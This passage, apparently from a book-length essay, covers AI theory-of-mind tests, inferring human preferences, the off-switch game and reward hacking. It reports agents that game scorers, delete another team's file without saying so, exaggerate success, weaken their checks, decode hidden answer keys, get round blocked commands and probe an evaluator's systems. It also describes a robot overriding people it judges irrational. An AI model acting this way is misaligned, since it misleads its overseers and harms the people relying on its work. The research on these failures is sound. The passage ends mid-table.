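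Stories like these appear throughout the psychology literature, and therefore in training data. A model may be matching familiar wording to the usual answer without working out what the character can see.

The simplest form of this objection largely no longer applies to newer models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new altered stories based on Ullman's principles, since his own might by then have entered training data. Reasoning models handled the changes more reliably than other models. The researchers think these models have become steadier at reaching the right answer, but doubt that they have acquired a new form of social reasoning.

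In a separate experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 put almost 100% probability on the place where a character wrongly believed an object to be. It showed no "curse of knowledge", the human tendency to let what we know affect our guesses about what others believe. GPT-4o was erratic on the same test, and in one condition put only 43% probability on the correct answer.

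There is also some evidence from inside models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Zhu and colleagues, who trained probes on two fairly small models as they processed false-belief stories. The probes could read off separately what the character believed and what was true. Simply matching the wording of the question would hardly require a model to represent the two separately.

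Answering a question about a belief is easier than acting on the answer. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sally-Anne* with a game in which two copies of a model have to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy plays a person with a given job. Suppose one is a doctor, the other is a chef, and the words are "stethoscope", "whisk", "gloves" and "house". If both know each other's jobs, they should pick "gloves", which suits both. If only the doctor knows the other's job, the doctor should go along with the chef and pick "whisk". If neither knows the other's job, both should pick "house", the common word unrelated to either job.

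The study covered 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, chose the expected word in nearly every game where at least one player knew the other's job. When only one player knew, most of the other models succeeded in 20% to 30% of games, usually because the player who knew more did not account for its partner knowing less. When neither player knew, even Gemini struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. The usual failure was choosing the word for the player's own job.

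Most of the 14 models were small, and the researchers compared their scores with the best strategy, not with the scores of human pairs. The game is therefore good evidence that a model can have information about what someone knows and fail to use it, but not that people would do better. Similarly, if asked, the complaints agent might say that a polite customer is furious, yet still close her file.

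### A model trained on human choices

One way to improve how a model represents people is to train it on what they do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and wrote out each experiment in ordinary language. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to predict the choices, and named the result Centaur. They kept the original weights fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

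The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by the probability it gave to the choice a person made. Centaur's average score was equivalent to a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialist models psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment.

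Centaur also predicted choices in experiments it had not trained on. Its training data included a learning task with a story about spaceships, and it did well on a version with flying carpets instead. It predicted people's answers to logic problems better than its base model did, although the researchers had left all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. In a game where people had to predict the moves of either a human or an artificial player, it predicted the human's moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial player's only 35%, much as the human participants had.

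These results suggest that the errors Liu and colleagues found are not a fixed limit on language models. A model trained on enough examples of real choices can learn much of what it did not learn from human writing.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubted that Centaur understood the experiments at all. They chose the four tasks it had predicted best and removed or changed parts of its input. It still beat the specialist models on all four without any instructions, and also when the instructions told it always to answer with the letter J. When they deleted everything except the record of earlier choices, it still beat the specialist models on two. They concluded that Centaur was exploiting statistical patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

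The test with the letter J is weaker than it looks. Centaur was meant to predict what a person would do, and the record it was given showed someone who had not always pressed J. A sensible predictor would give that record more weight than the instruction. The test that left only the earlier choices is more damaging, because it shows how much of the score can come from button-pressing habits. But Centaur did significantly better with the full text than without it, so it was using more than those habits. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the criticism does not refute the broader project but has shifted the burden of proof.

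Other critics object that Centaur has abilities no person has. Science (2025) reported complaints that it could recall far too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. A group of cognitive scientists, in a paper also titled *Centaur*, argues that the model has nothing corresponding to the basic limits of the human mind and therefore behaves implausibly when an experiment changes in simple ways. The group values the collection of experiments more than the model.

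### When a prediction counts as an explanation

Much of the dispute about Centaur concerns what accurate prediction proves. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it, and explaining it. A system that predicts well and then invents a convincing reason for each prediction would appear to explain people's choices. Wang argues that researchers who claim a system explains choices need evidence that such a system could not produce.

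Suppose a model correctly predicts that a customer will pay £50 for a warranty and explains that she hates uncertainty. If that explanation is right, it should also predict what she does when the offer changes. She should lose interest in a warranty that pays out only half the time, even at half the price, because it would leave her uncertain about the repair bill. If she actually bought the warranty because a salesman made her feel foolish for refusing, she might accept the half-price offer just as readily. A model with the wrong explanation can predict her choices correctly for months and then fail when the firm changes its terms.

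## Can what people want be worked out from how they behave?

A system that acts for someone rarely gets a full list of what that person wants, so it has to infer some of it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want by observing their behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the method under that name in 1998, and engineers have since used it to plan routes in Google Maps and to steer driverless vehicles through heavy traffic. In jobs like these, the system only has to perform well, even if it hasn't captured anyone's real aims. An agent that looks after someone's health or money has to get those aims right, and behaviour alone is not enough to determine them.

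### Noisy rationality

To get from behaviour to wants, a system needs an assumption about how wants produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three common ones. The strictest is that people always choose the best available action. Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, is the assumption that they make random mistakes, and that bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. The third, maximum causal entropy, is a close relative in which people also prefer to keep their behaviour varied. Noisy rationality has a simple formula:

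P(a | s) ∝ e^(β × Q(s, a))

P(a | s) is the probability that a person in situation s takes action a. Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and then choosing perfectly, with later rewards usually counting for less. β (beta) stands for how rational the person is. ∝ means "in proportion to", so the probability of each action is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all available actions.

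Suppose a customer with a broken oven can ask for a replacement, which is worth 2 to her, or a refund, which is worth 1. If β is 0, she picks at random. If β is 1, she asks for the replacement 73% of the time, and if β is 3, 95% of the time. A learning system uses Bayes' rule, as in the experiment with bags of sweets, to reverse the formula and find the rewards that best explain her choices.

Developers make much the same assumption when they train a language model on human ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the usual method uses one fixed β, which treats every departure from rationality as random noise. But a rater who likes flattery will keep rating it highly, so collecting more ratings does not average out the error. The paper proposes varying β so that ratings likely to be biased count for less.

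### Two unknowns and one observation

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a system could learn from people's behavior if it assumed nothing about how rational they are. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a planner that turns a reward into a policy, π, which is a rule for what the person does in every situation. The system sees only the resulting policy, p(R) = π. Different pairs can produce the same policy, so the system can't work out R from π alone, just as someone told that two numbers multiply to 12 can't work out the first number.

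Their Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p that turns R into π, so that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. This planner fits the behaviour whatever R is, so the behaviour can't rule out any reward. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the system knows what the person would do in every situation.

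Three of the pairs that fit are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates everything they do. The reward is −1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

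Every sensible explanation of someone's behavior also has an opposite that fits the behavior equally well. Suppose the person's true reward is R and they choose actions using planner p. Let −p be a planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. Given −R, −p behaves as p does given R, so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same policy. A system could therefore observe someone perfectly and still conclude that they want the opposite of what they actually want.

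Armstrong and Mindermann then use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper could do. Regret is how much more reward the helper could have obtained for the person than it did. Whatever the helper does, its regret will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. In the simplest case, the helper must choose between two actions without knowing which is worth 1 to the person and which is worth −1. Choosing wrongly gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1, and no other strategy can guarantee a lower average.

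### A smoker who says she wants to quit

Suppose a woman smokes every day and says she wants to stop. Every few weeks she buys nicotine patches, uses them for two days and goes back to cigarettes. A household AI agent does her shopping and has a complete record of this. The record fits at least four interpretations of what she wants.

| What she wants | How she turns it into action | What a helper would do |
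|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly | Order more cigarettes before she runs out, and patches on the days she usually buys them |
| To stop smoking and be healthy | She tries to get it, but cravings usually defeat her | Leave cigarettes off the shopping list and help her through the third day |
| Nothing | By habits that would be the same whatever she wanted | Anything, because no outcome is better for her than another |
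| To keep smoking and fall ill | She tries to get the opposite, but cravings usually defeat her | Cancel the patches and encourage her to smoke more |

The last reading, the mirror image of the second, is absurd, but nothing in the record contradicts it. Asking her wouldn't settle the matter, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and each reading includes a planner that would produce that answer. For example, someone who wanted to smoke might say she was quitting because her family would like to hear it.

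Most people would choose the second reading, though some might hesitate between it and the first. A system that assumes people act rationally apart from random errors would lean towards the first, because she smokes far more often than she abstains. Language models might do the same, because they overestimate how rational people are.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule, known as Occam's razor, is not enough to work out what people want from how they behave. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

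Any pair that fits must reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The degenerate pairs add almost nothing to that minimum, because once a program describes what the smoker does, one more line can state that she wants nothing. The mirror image adds only two minus signs to the sensible explanation, so favouring the simpler program doesn't separate those two either.

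The sensible explanation has to include more, namely how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The explanation must also take a side where people disagree about what counts as rational. In another study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

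This last part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. In the published reviews of the conference version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NeurIPS 2018), one reviewer wanted more support for the claim that sensible explanations are complex, and later found the reply convincing. The same reviewer thought that the regret bound added little to Everitt's result and that the argument about simplicity was the real contribution. Another complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without testing any humans. The theorem holds for any agent, so it doesn't depend on such tests, but the paper doesn't show how often a practical system would pick a bad explanation.

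### What a slightly wrong model costs

In practice, a system makes some assumption about the planner, and that assumption will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors are harmless. None are harmless if the system assumes that people always choose the best action. If it assumes noisy rationality, it can have the wrong value of β and still rank every course of action in the right order. Even if the person's mistakes don't follow the noisy-rationality formula, the reward it learns gives the correct best actions, provided that the person takes the best action more often than any other. The smoker doesn't meet this condition on the second reading, because what she does most often is what she wants to stop doing.

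In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases. When the system had a correct model of a person's bias, the bias sometimes made it easier to infer what they wanted. Wrongly assuming that the person was noisily rational made the inferences far worse than the biases themselves did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and took a nearby reward, unaware of a distant one. The system assumed the person could see the distant reward, so it inferred that this reward couldn't be much better.

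Researchers disagree about whether small errors in the model of a person's behaviour lead to only small errors in the conclusions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one result on each side. The unfavourable result is that, however close the assumed model is to real behaviour, there can be a person for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. But constructing such a person required distorting behaviour at exactly the actions the system happened to observe, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

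Hong and colleagues showed that the expected error in the inferred reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the model of people, so a better model lowers the limit on the error. This result needs an assumption called log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model from a near-perfect player towards the real players, the error in the inferred goal shrank steadily. The system had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. What someone wants from life has many more parts, which can trade off against each other.

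Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They argue that Hong and colleagues' measure of the distance between two rewards is misleading, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank every option in opposite order. Using a measure that depends on the ranking, they proved that even a tiny error in the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one.

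Suppose a person gets a bonus on entering a room and loses it on leaving. With the right discount rate, the two cancel over any route, so the system can't detect the bonuses and doesn't need to. With a slightly wrong rate, a small fraction of each bonus remains. Bonuses of any size fit the person's behaviour, so that remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about. For example, if the bonus is 1,000,000 and the error is 0.001, the remainder is 1,000.

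This worst case rules out a guarantee, but an ordinary system need not go that far wrong, particularly if it considers only modest and simple rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that such a restriction might help, but the person's true reward would then have to be among those the system considers. In practice, neither paper gives a developer a way to check that a particular person is one of the easy cases.

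### Erring on the side of irrationality

A developer who has to guess β, the measure of how rational a person is, should probably guess low. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) simulated agents moving around a grid at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal. They trained a system on each kind of agent under each of the four assumed levels, and repeated this 30 times. When the system saw very few demonstrations, it did best if it assumed the agent was less rational than it really was. Overall, slightly underestimating rationality seemed better than overestimating it.

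*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) had already reported that overestimating a person's rationality does more harm than underestimating it, and explained why. When a person mistakenly picks an option worth d less to them than the best one, the formula gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−β × d) under their true reward. If d is 2 and the system assumes that β is 1, the limit is about 14%, so the system still treats the true reward as plausible. If it assumes that β is 5, the limit is about 0.005%, and one mistake is enough to make it nearly rule out the true reward. A system that assumes less rationality learns more slowly but is less likely to rule out the true reward because of a mistake.

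This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong β is harmless, because they assume that the system has seen enough to know the person's whole policy. A real assistant may have seen only a dozen choices. The advice also comes from tests on simulated agents whose mistakes were random. For the smoker, a lower β would make the system less sure that she wants to smoke, but the system would still favor that conclusion.

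Another way to hedge is to keep every reward that fits the person's behavior and choose the action whose worst result across those rewards is least bad. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose this in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The first two readings of the smoker, with invented scores for harm, illustrate the method. Ordering cigarettes scores 0 if she wants to smoke and 10 if she wants to quit. Hiding them scores 8 and 0, and leaving her to buy her own scores 2 and 3. The cautious helper leaves her to buy her own, because the worst score is then only 3. If the helper also takes the mirror-image reading seriously, it may find no action with an acceptable worst case. Lazzati and Metelli concede that some problems are like this, and that the helper then needs more information or has to settle for a weaker guarantee.

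People may also still be finding out what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers. The paper assumes that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice. But without further assumptions, no method can reliably recover how much the person values the alternatives. A system may therefore learn that the person likes thrillers best without learning what to suggest when there are none left.

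### How people read one another

People infer each other's wants all the time and often agree, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions can't come from observation, because an observer needs them to choose between different readings of the same behavior.

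They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and stays in. She may want the money and expect to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and believe from his confident manner that he has the only hand that could beat hers. She acts the same way whether she wants to win or lose. If her reasoning uses the odds of the cards, she wants the money, and if it uses Bob's manner, she wants to flatter him. But an observer who looked inside her brain would have to know which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob. Researchers have the same difficulty interpreting patterns inside a language model.

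A language model might learn from text the assumptions people share about why others make the choices they do. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. People assume that she wanted small classes, not that she chose Brown because it comes first in the alphabet. The standard statistical method for learning preferences doesn't include these assumptions about which reasons are likely, but a language model asked to explain a choice in words usually gives sensible reasons.

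The researchers used those reasons to predict people's choices. A language model wrote reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and grouped them into ten themes, such as privacy and tradition for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The researchers then located each theme as a direction in the numerical representation of the options, and fitted a model of each participant's preferences using only those themes. Each participant made 20 choices. In the groups that only made choices, about 150 people for each subject, this model predicted held-out choices better than one using ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

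Random directions are a weak baseline. The researchers also tried the ten directions along which the options varied most, which a standard statistical technique can find without using reasons. The predictions were about as good for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas, so the shared assumptions may explain only part of the gain.

Other participants could correct the system's guesses about what they liked by confirming or deleting statements. This raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas. It made no significant difference for films, but participants still clearly preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes. People can therefore prefer a description of what they want even when it predicts their choices no better.

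The experiment doesn't refute the theorem, because more accurate predictions of choices still fit every interpretation of the smoker's behavior. It does suggest that human writing could give a system the assumptions it needs to rule out the absurd interpretations. Those assumptions will include human errors, such as the habit of treating other people's choices as more deliberate than they are.

### Letting a person switch the system off

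If a system can't be sure what someone wants, it can let them correct it. Assistance games model this idea. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an assistance game as one in which a human and a robot take turns acting towards the human's objective, which the robot doesn't know at the start. The human may choose an action because of what it will teach the robot, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning the system only watches the person act as they normally would.

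People need enough ways to show what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) examines games in which the person has fewer possible actions than possible preferences, so some preferences have no action of their own to signal them. If the environment can also respond to what the players do, then in some of these games every learning method keeps losing reward at a steady rate.

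The best-known example is the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, described in 2017. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether the person would want it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The robot's options are then worth:

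- Acting alone: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Deferring to a person who never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot's sole aim is to get the person what they want, and it gains 3 by deferring only because it isn't sure the action is good. If it were sure, acting and deferring would both be worth 10, and it would have no reason to ask.

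Now suppose the person errs at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. They stop a good action with probability e, so the good case contributes 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e), or 7 − 7e. They allow a bad action with probability e, so the bad case contributes −3e. Deferring is therefore worth 7 − 10e, which is 6 at an error rate of 0.1 and 3 at 0.4. Acting alone is worth 4, so deferring is better only when e is below 0.3.

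In this game, the threshold of 0.3 is also the chance that the action is bad. For any probability p above one half that the action is good, the threshold is 1 − p, so the robot should defer only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be. A robot that is 95% sure will ignore anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. If the true probability is only 0.7, it will act alone for an expected value of 4, when deferring to someone who errs 10% of the time would have been worth 6.

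Assuming that people are less rational than they are was the cautious choice when the system was only learning from them, but here it can lead the robot to override them. Suppose a person errs 20% of the time and the robot believes the figure is 40%. The robot values deferring at 3 when the true value is 5, and so it overrides the person. Smitha Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot that serves someone's preferences well shouldn't blindly obey them when they are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann noticed the general problem, which they call the darker side of that argument. Such a robot would take control away from an irrational person.

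A person's error rate depends on what they want. If the smoker tells her agent to put cigarettes back on the shopping list, she is right on the first reading and mistaken on the second. The agent can count how often she overrules it, but it can't count how often she is wrong to do so until it has decided what she wants.

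## What goes wrong when a goal is stated badly?

Telling an AI system what you want may be no safer than letting it work this out from your behaviour, because people state only part of a goal and expect the listener to know the rest. A system that pursues only the stated part can reach a result nobody wanted, as the complaints agent did when it closed every file unread on Thursday night. Researchers saw this in video games and simulated robots years before they saw it in language models.

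### The boat that never finished

Most players of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets laid out along the route, not by progressing round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on this score by reinforcement learning. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more on average than human players.

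OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. A person playing the game would have tried to finish without being told to, because people know that the point of a race is to finish and that the targets are extras.

Designers often add rewards like these deliberately, so that a system has something to learn from before it can complete the whole task. This is called reward shaping. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) warns that shaping can change which behaviour scores best. Potential-based shaping avoids this by giving points for moving towards the goal and taking them back for moving away, so that going round in a circle earns nothing. The targets in CoastRunners, by contrast, gave points again on every lap.

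### Assumptions that nobody writes down

By 2020 Krakovna and her colleagues at Google DeepMind had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming. In one, from a 2017 experiment, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The agent's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching it. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it, so that its bottom face was on top. A person would have assumed that the red block should end up upright on the blue one. To state this fully, the designers would have had to require that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

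Using a human judge in place of a formula doesn't remove the problem. In another experiment from 2017, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and judged how well it grasped an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to grasp it. The judges had assumed that the video showed what was happening, but a person doing the task would have known that it was only evidence of a grasp. Training a language model on human approval can similarly teach it to flatter its users.

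Some unexpected solutions are welcome. Krakovna and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It surprised human experts and was pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to distinguish solutions like this from the flipped block, because the difference depends on what the designer would have wanted.

They also describe a system that directs road traffic. Its designers might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes and that the system can't affect the standard it has to meet. But if its goal is to satisfy drivers, it could raise its score either by giving good directions or by nudging drivers towards places that are easier to reach. Researchers use the term reward tampering for cases where a system changes the measure of its own success.

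### Goodhart's law and the goods left out

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials try to use it to guide policy. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A short queue of complaints is normally a good sign, because staff shorten it mainly by solving problems. Once a short queue became the complaints agent's target, the manager could learn little from it about the customers.

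*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things but gives an AI system a goal that mentions only some of them. The paper identifies the exact conditions under which pursuing any such incomplete goal without limit makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad.

Suppose a firm has twelve hours of staff time a day to divide among answering messages, closing files and mending ovens. The value of the day is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each job, so all three matter and each extra hour on one job adds less than the hour before. The firm starts with two hours on messages, two on files and eight on ovens. The manager tells an AI system to improve messages and files, and forgets to mention ovens. The system moves time from ovens to messages and files in equal amounts.

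| Hours on messages, files and ovens | The system's score (messages and files only) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The true value rises at first because the ovens were getting more than their share. It peaks at the even split and then falls, while the system's score keeps rising. A manager who compares each day with the first will see an improvement until less than an hour of oven time is left. Most of the damage comes after that, so early results are a poor guide to later ones.

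The loss in this example has a limit, because a square root can't be negative. If the value were the sum of the logarithms of the hours, it would start at 3.47, reach 4.16 at the even split, and then fall without limit as oven time approached zero. That is closer to the case that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, and it fits goods that people can't do without, such as safety.

They also showed that two changes to the set-up can improve the results. The first lets the goal refer to everything in the situation, including things nobody listed. A rule against changing the oven hours would keep the firm at its starting value of 5.66, which is better than 4.90 but gives up the possible gain. The second lets the person revise the goal as the work goes on. A manager who notices the ovens at (5, 5, 2) and adds them to the goal will get the even split. This works only if somebody looks at the ovens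 and the damage can be reversed.

### What counts as cheating now

Most systems that game their goals today are language-model agents doing programming, research or security tasks. Many writers call any such behaviour reward hacking, whether it happens in training or afterwards. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used the term for agents that exploited bugs in its scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that the models could say, when asked, that users didn't want this behaviour.

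Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for December 2026 gives the share of runs in which agents using each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermined it, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

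OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and four models with openly published weights in 16.6% to 44.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The uncertainty is considerable (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but it is much too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

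Even the best of these rates may be too high for an agent that works all day. Gray Swan, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, wants a rate very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. At 4.1%, it is about 98%.

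A model's rate also depends heavily on the test. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate there too, but it was 11%. The next lowest was Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, and Grok had 78%.

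The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and takes a shortcut the task wasn't meant to allow. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers security exercises in which models must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Some models searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked systems that were not the target. All five models tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. AISI used a language model to find these cases and treats its figures as minimums because that monitor may have missed some. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one, without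 a judge.

These counts include both agents that used a loophole nobody had mentioned and agents that broke a written rule, as some did in AISI's exercises. The designer had stated the rule in the second kind of case, so the rates don't measure how often people state goals badly, and better-written goals would prevent only some of the failures.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

Cheating can make it hard to tell what a model is able to do. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. The test estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure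 and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher estimate is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

Developers report some of this in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. In its card for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges that the model cheated on some tasks and made up research results. The card for GPT-6.2 is more encouraging in some ways, but according to a passage thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Its 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios may therefore be lower than its rate in real work, though the worst models scored so much higher that most of the difference is probably real.

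Agents also cheat outside tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study by the research group Transluce of real coding sessions. Transluce found many cases in which agents exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and judged nearly 2% of the transcripts severe.

### Why better models find more loopholes

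A more capable system searches more of the possible ways to score well, including some the designer never considered. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a slight error in the specification may do no harm with a weak algorithm, which can't find the strange solution, but a lot of harm with a strong one. In the repair firm, a system that could move only four hours away from ovens would have stopped at the best possible split, while one that could move all eight would have carried on to the worst row in the table.

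Recent agents have sometimes taken elaborate routes to a goal. Rogero describes how Claude Opus 4.6, given questions to research on the web, sometimes worked out which published test it was taking and tried to find and decode the encrypted answers. Anthropic found two successful attempts and sixteen failures. When Qwen's developers blocked agents from using certain commands on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the agents tried to do the same thing with other commands. AISI once set a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

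Rogero's review found conflicting evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. The coding company Cursor reported that they do, except among OpenAI's models, and a test called ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, except among Anthropic's. SpecBench found less cheating from more capable models. AISI saw no clear trend and concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

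These results are compatible with the argument about search. A more capable model can use more loopholes, but it can also complete more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating on those tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to Rogero, one of the main findings was that models that behaved well on the standard tasks could start cheating on harder versions. A low rate of cheating on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well on hard ones.

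### What has reduced the rate

The most widely agreed remedy is to repair the tasks. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted past cases into eight recurring kinds of flaw and built BenchJack, which uses coding agents to look for ways to score without doing the work. By finding and repairing flaws, they cut the share of tasks that an agent could cheat on from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks. Repairs matter most in training, where each successful cheat teaches the model to cheat again.

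But developers can't repair a flaw they haven't noticed. Rogero recounts how several versions of ChatGPT began repeatedly mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a scoring model to reward a "nerdy" personality, and replies that mentioned mischievous creatures happened to score higher. The company then used some of those replies to train later models, which made the habit stronger. Nobody defining a nerdy tone would think to rule out this mistake.

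Clearer instructions have a mixed record. METR tried several additions to the prompt for one task in 2025, and Rogero reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
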